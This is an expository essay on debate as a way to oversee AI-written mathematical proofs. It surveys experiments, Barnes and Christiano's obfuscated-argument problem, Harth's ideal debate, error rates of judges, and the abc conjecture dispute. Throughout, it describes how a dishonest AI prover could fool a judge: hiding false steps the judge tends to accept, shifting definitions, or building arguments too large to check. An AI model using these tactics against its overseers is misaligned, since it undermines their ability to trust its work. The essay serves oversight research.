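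Changing how the critic searches can do more than repeating the search. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with the draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places and suggested repairs. Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived correction. Liu helped build OSVerify and write the Manin proof. These results also don't show how many errors OSVerify missed.

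The errors a critic misses could matter more under debate training than they do in these tests. Rewarding a prover for getting past the critic would discourage the errors the critic catches and reinforce the ones it misses. The errors left after training would be harder for that critic to catch than the errors in a benchmark. Shao and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem. As their prover improved, its flaws became harder to catch in a single attempt, so they retrained the critic on the prover's newest proofs.

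### When a model judge hears the critic

Finding the error only helps if the judge then rules correctly. A judge may need a debate because it lacks information or because it lacks skill, and many experiments have tested the first case. In a common design, the debaters can read a passage that the judge can't, so they can help just by quoting it. Someone checking a written-out proof already has the whole text but needs help judging it.

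In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate with weak models judging stronger ones, and included mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge could see everything. Debate helped little or not at all on these tasks. The same year, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used a related method, the prover-verifier game, to train provers over several rounds to write solutions that a small model could check. The solutions became easier to follow, but the researchers trained more for readable reasoning than for true conclusions.

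In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a weak judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and showed the judge both the problem and the proposed answer. In a debate, the critic read the prover's answer and could agree or disagree with it. In the comparison, the prover argued for its answer without a critic. They scored the judge on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

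The experiments used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Debate raised the judge's score by 14.0 to 15.7 points for three pairs, though one of those gains fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. It made no clear difference for the other two pairs. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before.

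In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge did less of the work itself when a critic was present. For example, gpt-oss-20B worked through the answer itself in 67–82% of the sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the critic's objection when it should have tested it.

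Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. The judge reached the same verdict with or without further replies 94–99% of the time. This fits the three-move protocol, which has no rebuttals. However, a judge can test an objection to a program by working through a single input on which the program fails, and there may be no comparably easy way to check a disputed step in a research proof.

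### What experts found in AI-written research proofs

The second and third rounds of First Proof provide the best evidence of how experts judge such steps. For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems with known but unpublished solutions. Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 answers, with at least two referees per answer, without knowing which system had written them. The editors passed 17, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19.

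The third round, in October 2026, went better. First Proof (2026) reported that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Systems now lost points for wrong answers, to encourage them not to answer when they had no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and that three of its five submitted answers counted as correct. So Siege was still sometimes confident in a proof that the referees would not accept.

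Referees in the second round reported that AI systems often wrote out the routine parts of a proof in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest step, calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain the result. A critic should therefore check the hardest step most closely, because attention spread evenly over the proof would mostly be wasted on routine parts.

Some of these errors are easy to expose. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove, and the paper does not contain it. A judge who had never studied geometry could confirm that the theorem is missing by looking up the cited page.

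Another of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's errors takes more knowledge to find. In a proof about random processes, it cited a result as holding everywhere, when the result holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning that there may be exceptions so rare that they have probability zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". Once a critic has isolated it, though, a judge can compare the proof's wording with that of the cited result.

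The referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer to a problem about matroids, which are abstract structures that generalise the idea of independence, or ask for major revisions. At a crucial point, the answer made a claim and cited two sources for it, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the missing argument and came to think that the claim is probably true, but that proving it would take substantial work. The editors rejected the answer. Even if a critic had pointed to this claim, the judge would still have had to assess a statement that experts thought was probably true but could not readily prove.

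## When a single step cannot be judged on its own

The referees of the matroid proof agreed on what the disputed claim meant, but a judge may not even know what a claim means. Suppose a debate has come down to one line of a proof, "Clearly, f is continuous." The word "clearly" replaces an argument that may be trivial or may be the hardest part of the proof. The definition of f may be twelve pages back and use a space from page 3. "Continuous" may have a slightly different meaning in the theorem that the prover is about to apply. The judge may also never have learned what continuity is.

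Distance is the easiest of these problems to deal with, because in the three-move protocol the critic already gives the judge the earlier lines on which a step relies, and can give the definitions too. But definitions use other definitions. If each one uses three further terms and none repeats, five levels contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 definitions. The judge can sometimes ignore all of them, as with the free functor, where the reasoning was sound whatever the words meant. But when a step depends on what a definition says, the judge has to read much more than three lines.

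When the prover writes "clearly, f is continuous", the critic can ask for the missing argument. Barnes and Christiano found that in free-form debates a dishonest debater could avoid precise answers and steer the discussion away from weak points. They therefore gave debates a fixed format in which each debater states a set of claims and may object to the other's. One claim and the objection to it then become the whole subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. If that claim is that f is continuous, the prover has to defend it and can't move the discussion to another part of the proof.

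A critic can abuse this format by asking "why?" about every line or by repeatedly returning to the same question, so that the debate never reaches anything the judge can check. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano deduct a small part of a debater's score each time it chooses to go a level deeper, and the debate ends when neither side will accept the deduction.

### A word with two meanings

Ambiguity is harder to deal with, because each step can look fine on its own. One example uses only the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, which are 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 and so on. The product of any two of them is also on the list. A prover offers this argument about them.

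1. In this system, 9 is prime.
2. If a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors.
3. 9 divides 21 × 21, because 21 × 21 = 441 = 9 × 49.
4. So 9 divides 21.

The conclusion is plainly false. But if the critic challenges line 1, the prover can define a prime as a number greater than 1 that isn't the product of two smaller numbers on the list. The only smaller numbers on the list are 1 and 5, so 9 qualifies. If the critic challenges line 2, the prover can define a prime as a number greater than 1 with the property in line 2. Mathematicians use both definitions, and for ordinary whole numbers they give the same primes. A judge who hears only one of these disputes will rule for the prover.

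Barnes and Christiano compare this trick to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made its statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has since moved to.

Suppose the debate has reached line 2, and the prover says that "prime" has the second meaning. The critic asks the copy what "prime" meant in the proof. If the copy gives the first meaning, the critic quotes the answer to the judge, who can see that the prover has changed its definition. The prover could learn to give the second meaning every time, whichever line is being debated. The critic can then rely on that answer and attack line 1 instead, because 9 divides 21 × 21 without dividing 21. The prover must either contradict itself or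 commit to one definition, and each definition makes one of the lines false.

Cross-examination also extends what debate can settle in principle. Barnes and Christiano used it to go from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Such a solution may be far too long to write down, but all-powerful debaters can still debate it, because copies of a debater that can't communicate have to answer questions about any part of it consistently, as though the whole text existed.

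The method has limits even for a short proof. A copy might answer that "prime" has "its usual meaning", which is consistent but doesn't help the judge. The critic then has to ask a sharper question, and the judge has to count a refusal to answer against the prover. The critic must also notice that the word has two meanings. If the prover and critic share a confusion, every copy will share it.

Some statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false, even when every word has one meaning. "The largest prime is odd" is an example, since there is no largest prime. Barnes and Christiano avoid classifying such statements by making the debate about which of two answers is better. The critic can answer that no largest prime exists, and the judge can prefer that answer without deciding whether the original was false or meaningless.

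### True subclaims that don't support the claim

A prover can also mislead the judge without making a false subclaim. Suppose the claim is that n² − n + 41 is prime for every positive whole number n, and the prover gives forty subclaims, one for each n from 1 to 40. The values run from 41 to 1,601 and all forty are prime, so a critic who has to challenge one of the subclaims will lose.

To deal with this, Barnes and Christiano add an extra question to every round, asking which side's answer is better given the claims made so far. The critic can debate that question, which they call the meta-debate. Here the critic would point out that n = 41 gives 41², so forty true cases don't establish the general claim.

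In mathematics, the judge must also decide whether the subclaims imply the claim. A single counterexample can show that they don't, but confirming that they do is harder. In a long proof, each subclaim may be simple, while the reason they imply the claim is the main idea of the paper. The critic can then steer the debate to that inference, which the judge is least able to follow, even if the proof is correct.

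### Harth's ideal debate

In Rafael Harth's model of an "ideal debate", the link between the subclaims and the claim is itself a statement that either side may dispute. The model consists of all the statements that a particular judge might consider, each with a number that measures how hard the judge would find it to verify. A statement can be easy to understand but hard to verify. For example, most people can understand the claim that, given any finite set of primes, one can construct another prime, but they may not see why it is true.

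An explanation of a statement s is a list of statements s₁, …, sₙ, plus a final item stating that s₁, …, sₙ together imply s. Anyone who disputes s must therefore dispute at least one item in the explanation. The debate begins when the prover gives an answer and an explanation of it. The critic points to one item. The prover then either explains that item in the same way or ends the debate, in which case the judge tries to verify the item. The prover wins only if the judge succeeds, and a judge who is 80% confident has not succeeded.

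Harth illustrates this with a linear algebra exercise about a map T on seven-dimensional space. The exercise is to show that T² + T + I isn't nilpotent, where I is the map that changes nothing. A map is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into zero. The explanation, slightly condensed here, has six items.

1. There is a nonzero vector v that T simply multiplies by some real number λ.
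2. T² + T + I multiplies v by λ² + λ + 1.
3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.
4. This number is greater than zero.
5. So T² + T + I never turns v into zero, however often one applies it.
6. Items 1 to 5 imply that T² + T + I isn't nilpotent.

A judge who remembers school algebra can verify items 3 and 4 without knowing what a vector is. For item 1, the judge can look up a theorem without understanding its proof. Items 2 and 6 need some explanation of specialist terms, so a critic trying to confuse the judge will choose one of them.

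The prover's plans for every choice the critic might make form a tree. The critic's choices determine a path through the tree, and the difficulty of a path is the difficulty of the statement where it ends. If 1 is the hardest level that the judge can handle, Harth's hypothesis is that the true answer to every question in the range of interest satisfies

min (over trees) max (over paths in the tree) difficulty ≤ 1.

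The prover picks the tree whose hardest path is as easy as possible, and the critic then picks the hardest path. The hypothesis is that the judge can still verify the statement at the end of that path.

Harth proves that the answers meeting this condition can also be described by building a set in steps. The set starts with every true statement the judge can verify directly. Each later step adds every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of statements already in the set. An honest prover can win for exactly the answers that eventually enter the set. The proof is by induction on the depth of the tree. Trees for all the items in an explanation combine into a tree for the statement they explain, and removing the top of a tree leaves a tree for each item.

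This makes the hypothesis precise, but the prover may be unable to find a suitable tree even if one exists. Harth assumes debaters powerful enough to search every possible explanation. A weaker prover may miss the one explanation the judge could follow, and a weaker critic may miss the statement the judge would have rejected.

The hypothesis also covers only honest provers, leaving open whether a dishonest prover could win too. Harth argues that every explanation of a false statement must contain a false item, because anything implied by true items is itself true. A perfect critic can therefore keep pointing to a false item until the debate ends on one. To win, the prover would need that item to look simple and obviously true. That sounds very hard, but Harth still suspected that running the game exactly as described would be a disaster, because a highly capable prover decides when to stop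 and might manipulate the judge.

Harth acknowledged that the model has no place for defining terms. This is a serious omission for mathematics, where a good definition can turn a hard statement into an easy one. In the model, each statement's difficulty for the judge is fixed, and the judge learns nothing during the debate. A definition can also be faulty, but the judge can't verify it like the other items because it isn't true or false. Suppose a prover defines the "size" of a fraction a/b as a + b. Then 1/2 has size 3 and 2/4 has size 6, although they are the same number, so the definition doesn't give one half a single size.

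That fault is easy to bring into the debate, because the prover has to add the claim that equal fractions always have the same size, and the critic can attack it. A concept that takes a specialist two years to learn is harder to bring in. Harth was still fairly hopeful, reasoning that following an argument seems to require only a limited set of skills, as formal logic suggests, and put the chance that ideal debate would work at perhaps 60%. But a proof that uses only elementary rules may be vastly longer than one that uses the right concepts, and the prover would have to produce the longer proof.

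### A critic who looks for the judge's mistakes

If the judge rules against the prover whenever it is in doubt, it will accept fewer bad proofs, but a dishonest critic can defeat good ones more easily. Suppose a correct proof has 10,000 steps and the judge would wrongly reject 0.1% of them, or about ten. A critic who chose a step at random would win once in a thousand debates, but a critic who knows the judge's weaknesses will choose one of those ten and win every time.

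If the judge is wrong about one step in a thousand, and its mistakes fall independently on different steps, the chance that a 10,000-step proof contains none of them is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. To keep the chance that the proof contains a step the judge gets wrong below 1%, the judge could be wrong about only one step in a million.

These figures assume that the judge makes the same mistake every time. If mistakes come from tiredness or bad luck, the critic can't predict them, so choosing carefully doesn't help. But a majority vote won't correct errors that most people share. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can cause such systematic errors even with an oversight method meant to help them. They reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show benefits from one simple method.

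A dishonest prover can use the same weakness by building a proof around a kind of false step that the judge tends to accept. The critic may then identify the false step and still lose. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training can favour errors that get past the judge as well as errors that get past the critic. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that do safety research and the people who review their work.

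Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, replies by separating the human from the procedure that consults the human. H is the human, whose answer to a given question may vary from one occasion to the next. M is everything else, including the structure of the debate, the point at which it consults H, and the training of the judges. A developer has to justify the claim that the combined system, M(H), is safe. M can only query H. If H's answers are noisy, M has to query H often enough to correct for the noise. If H is systematically wrong about some questions, M still has to reach a safe result.

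The three-move protocol doesn't meet this standard, because the verdict depends on a single answer from H. A more lenient version could let a prover who loses a ruling split the step into smaller ones and try again. Suppose the prover splits a true step into twenty, and the judge again misjudges 0.1% of steps independently. The critic then has only a 2% chance of finding another step that the judge would wrongly reject. But mistakes are rarely independent. A judge who rejected the original step because of a misconception about infinity will probably reject any smaller step that uses the same idea. A dishonest prover would also get a second chance, and could try many ways of splitting a false step until this judge would accept one.

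Any such scheme has to assume some limit on how often people are wrong. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how to set this limit, ε. Testing judges on proofs with known flaws would give their average error rate, not their error rate on the steps a debater would pick. Another approach is to require stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims change the conclusion only a little.

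### The dispute over Corollary 3.12

Even leading experts can narrow a disagreement to one place in a proof and still fail to resolve it. The best-known recent case concerns the abc conjecture, which dates from 1985. Suppose a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor and a + b = c, and let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 5 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, which is larger than c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are the same, so d is still 30, but c is much larger. The conjecture is that c is rarely much larger than d. More precisely, for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c > d^(1+ε). With ε = 0.1 and d = 30, d^(1+ε) is about 42, so 3 + 125 = 128 is one of these triples.

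Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. It used inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), a large new theory that very few other mathematicians could follow. That November, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that people who claim a proof are responsible for convincing other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out for themselves.

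In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix travelled to Kyoto and spent a week arguing with Mochizuki about the proof. They then wrote a report called *Why abc is still a conjecture*, as 鹭羽 (2026) recounts in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*. The dispute centred on Corollary 3.12 in the third of Mochizuki's papers. The corollary is an inequality, and if it is true, the abc conjecture follows, according to the online mathematics reference nLab.

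*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified picture of the argument, in which two copies of the whole numbers are matched by sending each nonzero x in one to xᴺ in the other. The matching respects multiplication, since (2 × 3)² = 2² × 3², but not addition, since (2 + 3)² is 25 while 2² + 3² is 13. It also multiplies a number's "height", log |x|, by N. Mochizuki claims that one can still compare the two copies within a common framework, and that the height comes out the same up to a small error. If h is the height and e is the error, then Nh ≤ h + e, so h ≤ e/(N − 1). The abc conjecture needs a bound of this kind, applied to certain curves.

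Scholze and Stix worked with a simplified version of the theory and concluded that the comparison fails. Mochizuki says they oversimplified it. Most mathematicians with an opinion side with Scholze and Stix, and nLab describes Mochizuki's proof of the corollary as incorrect, but Mochizuki hasn't conceded.

Kirti Joshi, who has put forward a related proof, disagrees with both sides. Joshi's *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) traces the problem to a definition. The proof compares and averages quantities from many "arithmetic holomorphic structures", and Joshi argues that Mochizuki's definition of these isn't precise enough to establish that even two different ones exist. If so, the gap is already present in Theorem 3.11, from which Mochizuki derives the corollary. The participants therefore disagree about whether there is an error and where the first one is.

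The dispute over Corollary 3.12 is evidence against the idea that a dispute becomes easy to settle once a capable critic has named a line, but it is weaker evidence against debate itself. The corollary is too large a step for a judge to check because it rests on hundreds of pages of theory, and a debate would have kept splitting the argument for it. The talks in Kyoto also had no judge, and nobody could question a copy of Mochizuki that didn't know which passage was under attack. But more splitting might not have been enough. If the disagreement is about whether two structures count as different, the smaller steps will involve the same concept, and the judge will need to understand it.

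A judge who counted doubt against the prover would have ruled for Scholze and Stix, much as O'Neil's rule implies. That verdict would mean only that Mochizuki hadn't shown the proof to be valid, not that it was invalid. An honest prover with a correct but very unfamiliar proof would lose for the same reason.

Mochizuki's group is now trying to write the argument in Lean. Mochizuki (2025) called this an important goal, and the 2026 progress report sets out five stages. The first is to derive Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. The group has split this derivation by adding an intermediate statement, "Theorem 3.11.5", which doesn't appear in the original papers. By April 2026 it had outline code for the last part, from 3.11.5 to 3.12, but the code wasn't detailed enough to release.

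Mochizuki sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate. Mochizuki says mathematicians won't study the theory seriously until they have some confidence in it, and they can't gain that confidence without studying it. Discussions with Lean experts who knew little about IUT ran into the same deadlock, and Mochizuki reports that writing the code broke it. This is one participant's account of unpublished work. Finishing the first stage would show only that the corollary follows from Theorem 3.11 as the group has encoded it. The second stage, which Mochizuki considers more important, is the proof of Theorem 3.11, where Joshi sees the gap.

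Another proof may settle the conjecture sooner. On December 7, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture and several other famous conjectures with the help of Claude. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), Alpöge credited the result to finding "the right definition". The first release contained only the statements in Lean, with a placeholder for each proof, and Alpöge said the proofs would follow soon. A complete proof would make abc a theorem, but mathematicians would still not know whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, just as the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem did not repair Kempe's earlier proof.

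## Splitting a proof into parts when nobody can find the error

A critic can search a proof for a false step only if somebody has written the proof down. That may be impossible for a result that an AI system has found by its own methods. The system might need ten thousand steps, each relying on patterns it learned in training, while a version that a person could check might need billions.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post that extends the work on doubly-efficient debate, gives a reason to think that a checkable version at least exists. It relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can imitate any computation with only a polynomial slowdown, so that T steps become at most T², T³ or some other fixed power of T. Whatever an AI system does is a computation, and so is human judgement. If the thesis is right,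 replacing the system's steps with steps that people can judge should increase their number only polynomially.

A polynomial increase can still make a proof impractically long. If 10,000 steps become 10,000³, the proof has a trillion steps, and at 30 words each it runs to 30 trillion words. The post suggests that such a gap could arise if the model has kept only some quick rules of thumb from its training dataset, because the human version might then be as long as the entire dataset.

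The thesis is also weaker than a mathematician would want. A person could check a list of every multiplication inside a neural network line by line, but the list would show only that the network gives a certain answer, which wouldn't prove the theorem.

### Halving a proof that nobody has written

In recursive debate, the prover expands only the disputed part of an argument instead of writing it all out in full. In a two-level debate, the prover writes the argument in its own steps, and the critic names one it thinks is wrong. The prover expands only that step into steps that a human judge can check. The critic names one of these, and the judge rules on it. If the argument has 1,000 of the prover's steps and each would expand into 1,000 smaller ones, the full version would have a million steps, but the prover writes only 2,000.

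Splitting a proof over more levels saves more work. In the simplest scheme that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes, each claim covers a run of consecutive steps and splits into two claims that each cover half of them. Suppose a proof has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, and the prover claims that all of them are valid. The prover splits this into two claims covering 524,288 steps each. The critic disputes one of them, and the prover splits that one into two claims covering 262,144 steps each. After 20 rounds a single step is left, which the prover writes out and the judge checks. Over those rounds, the prover has made 40 short claims and written out only one step.

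The critic must choose the half containing the error at every split. If only step 700,000 is false, it must choose the second half, then the first half of that, and so on. After one wrong choice, the debate covers only valid steps and can't return to the false one. A critic that chose at random would reach the false step about once in a million debates. A critic that was right 90% of the time at each split would reach it in 12% of debates, and one that was right 99% of the time would reach it in 82%.

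If the proof were written out, the critic could find the half with the error by reading. Here it isn't written out, so the critic has to know already which half to choose, and sometimes it does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a code reviewer who claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces what the function does, the reviewer objects to one call to a software library, and the dispute narrows to which version of the library is in use. The reviewer started with a specific failure and traced its cause. In mathematics, a counterexample can give the critic a specific failure to trace, as setting both letters to 1 did for the proof that 2 = 1.

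Li and colleagues point out that finding the false subclaim may take far more computing than writing the subclaims did. This is a serious obstacle for any debater less powerful than those in the 2018 theorem.

### A number whose factors nobody can find

A critic can be certain that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two large prime factors nobody has recovered.

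Showing that such a number is composite (not prime) is much easier than finding its factors. If p is any prime except 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and can test a 617-digit number in a fraction of a second. Nobody knows a method for factoring that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

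Now suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It splits the numbers between 1 and RSA-2048 into a thousand intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, because RSA-2048 has only two prime factors. The critic has run the Miller–Rabin test, so it knows that at least one claim is false, but it doesn't know which and has to pick an interval. If it picks one that contains no factor, the prover keeps splitting that interval until the debate reaches a single number, which doesn't divide RSA-2048. The judge does the division, finds a remainder and rules for the prover.

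If the critic could always pick the half of a range that contained a factor, it could find a factor of the number in about 2,000 halvings and break the encryption that depends on such numbers.

The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, and doesn't need to. Buhl and colleagues think obfuscated arguments like this one are the main reason a debate might reach a different verdict from a full examination. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the critic can do no better than guess at random.

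Arguments from experience can have the same structure. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes considered a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a recursive debate, the model would claim that the rule did well on each half of the training data, and the critic would have to dispute the claim about one half. But an efficient model keeps only the rule, not the record of how it performed, so neither debater can say which half to look at. A model's sense that a certain kind of inequality usually holds would be hard to defend or attack for the same reason.

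### What the judge sees

The critic can offer its own argument by reporting that the test found RSA-2048 composite and supplying a proof that the test is never wrong when it finds a number composite. The prover then repeats the critic's complaint, claiming that there is a mistake somewhere in that proof without being able to locate it.

The judge now faces two arguments. For each one, one debater claims that every step is correct and the other claims that some step is wrong. Checking individual steps hardly helps the judge because, as Barnes and Christiano observe, any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

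Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and the dishonest one contains a single false step. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 20/1,000, or 2%, chance of finding it. The other 98% of the time, the two arguments look the same. If the judge initially thought an argument was 50% likely to be honest, 20 checks that find no error would raise that to 1/(1 + 0.98), or about 50.5%. The judge would need to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the false one. In the proof with 2²⁰ steps, 20 checks would find a single false step about once in 52,000 attempts.

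Changing who has the burden of proof doesn't solve this. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues assumed in *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's earlier research on debate, that an argument was correct if the critic couldn't show a flaw in it. A dishonest prover can exploit that rule by making its argument very large. Under the opposite rule, a dishonest critic could defeat any long, correct proof by saying it must contain an error somewhere.

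The judge could tell the two arguments apart by having enough steps checked. But Barnes and Christiano note that with enough computing power for that, recursion is unnecessary. Both debaters can write out their full arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through them.

### Debates about melting ice

These worries grew out of experiments with people. In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had experts play the debaters. Most of their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short and deceptive puzzles. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The goal was for non-expert judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

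The team avoided questions that needed much formal mathematics because they were already fairly confident that debate would work on them. That confidence seems justified for a proof that somebody can write out in full, but it is harder to reconcile with the RSA example, which is entirely mathematical.

In free-form debates, even clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question did not reliably get it right. Cross-examination helped, as did a fixed format that allowed two to four claims and 250 characters per argument, but they did not solve the problem of arguments too big for either debater to understand.

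Barnes and Christiano continued the experiments with judges who had answered all five questions on critical reasoning correctly and at least one easy physics question wrong in a short screening test. This selected careful people who weren't physicists. They found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. At the early splits it was unclear which half contained the error, and they saw no easy way to find it except by examining every claim.

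The honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano drew trees of claims for honest answers, and with less than half of each tree filled in, there were already around 30 claims. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' widest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely, a difference that a judge with ten minutes and little knowledge of physics can't be expected to detect. To rule for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

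The evidence is weaker than later descriptions suggest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with and reviewed a number of these arguments, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works or systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. The team had also picked questions that confuse people, so someone with more practice might find the flaw in an argument that defeated these debaters. Barnes still thought the problem made debate much less powerful than the team had hoped.

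### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Barnes and Christiano express the loss in terms of complexity classes. If the debaters run in polynomial time instead of having unlimited computing power, the conclusions we can trust shrink from those about problems in PSPACE or NEXP to those about problems in the class MA.

The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and may lie. He gives Arthur one written message of polynomial length. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may make random choices, such as which lines to read. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a way of checking that meets two conditions:

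- When the answer is yes, some message makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3.
- When the answer is no, every message makes Arthur accept with probability at most 1/3.

If Arthur couldn't make random choices, this would be the class NP.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose that the honest critic is an efficient program, so the judge can run it without help. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses this idea in a proof about privacy, merging the critic and the judge into one checker that interacts with the prover. If the honest prover is also an efficient program, Merlin can send that program as his message. Arthur then runs the whole debate himself, asking for a human ruling whenever the judge would need one. The honest prover's program wins if the claim is true, and the honest critic beats whatever program Merlin sends if the claim is false.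 So any problem that such a debate can settle is in MA, provided that Arthur can consult the human.

More capable AI is unlikely to remove this limit. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) apply the extended Church–Turing thesis to AI. However intelligent a system becomes, it is still a computer, so they think it is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. AlphaFold does seem to solve such a problem when it predicts the shapes of proteins, but they think systems like it have probably learned something about the cases that occur in practice. A critic might likewise learn where human mathematicians tend to go wrong, but that wouldn't help it find an error that a prover has hidden in an unusual place.

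MA covers more of mathematics than it might seem to. It includes the question of whether a theorem has a proof of at most a million steps, because the prover can write the proof down and a program can check it. It doesn't help with theorems whose shortest checkable proof is too long to write down, and those theorems were the reason for wanting recursion.

The limit also doesn't mean a person has to do all the checking. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate can be applied to a tree of subclaims, leaving the human only one question to answer. But the debaters still have to go through the whole tree, which has 10²⁰ endpoints if every claim splits into ten and there are 20 levels.

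Barnes and Christiano still expect debate to work for some arguments that are too large for an unaided person, as long as the arguments are small compared with the computing power used in training. But they believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either that small or robust to a few errors.

### Can the judge recognise a hopeless argument?

One reply is that the two arguments about RSA-2048 differ. Factoring is known to be hard, so the critic's failure to find a factor gives the judge almost no information. A proof that a primality test works is fairly short, so if the prover can't find a mistake in it, there probably isn't one. Barnes made this point to Filan, and Barnes and Christiano accept that their example fails because of it. The judge could disallow any argument that requires the opponent to factor a large number.

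They doubt that the reply works in general, because few arguments are so obviously difficult. Mathematicians have believed some false proofs, such as Kempe's, for years, so failing to find an error doesn't show that there is none, even when the proof looks manageable. An honest argument may also look contrived, because experts often reach an answer through shortcuts and instinct, then have to convince a layperson with a long explanation that doesn't follow their original thinking.

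A reader of their post suggested that the critic could start a separate debate about whether the prover's argument is of the hopeless kind. This would help if the critic could explain its suspicion. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics, an argument from forces may look suspicious because an argument from energy would usually be simpler. But a judge who hasn't solved many such problems has no reason to trust that suspicion, and Barnes would not have had it in quantum physics.

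Another possibility is to give the critic more computing power and see whether the verdict changes. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one contributor expects this to settle many ordinary cases, such as a search for the best available option, because extra work gradually turns up better answers. In factoring, by contrast, a critic that has done half the work usually has no partial result to show. The search for an error in a proof lies in between. Each extra hour lets the critic rule out more steps, but the judge can't use any of that work unless the critic finds the false step.

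### Testing the prover with a planted answer

Cross-examination exposes a prover whose answers contradict each other, but in the RSA debate, copies of the prover can consistently answer that each interval contains no factor. Barnes and Christiano's rules already included cross-examination, and it didn't solve the problem. The critic needs a question that it can answer correctly and the prover can't.

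*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how the critic could make a problem with a planted solution, called a trapdoor instance. The critic secretly chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and shows the product to a copy of the prover that knows nothing about the debate. It then asks the copy whether the product has a factor in a certain interval, which contains one of the primes. If the copy says no, the critic reveals the prime, and the judge confirms by division that the copy was wrong. This shows that the prover claimed to know something it didn't.

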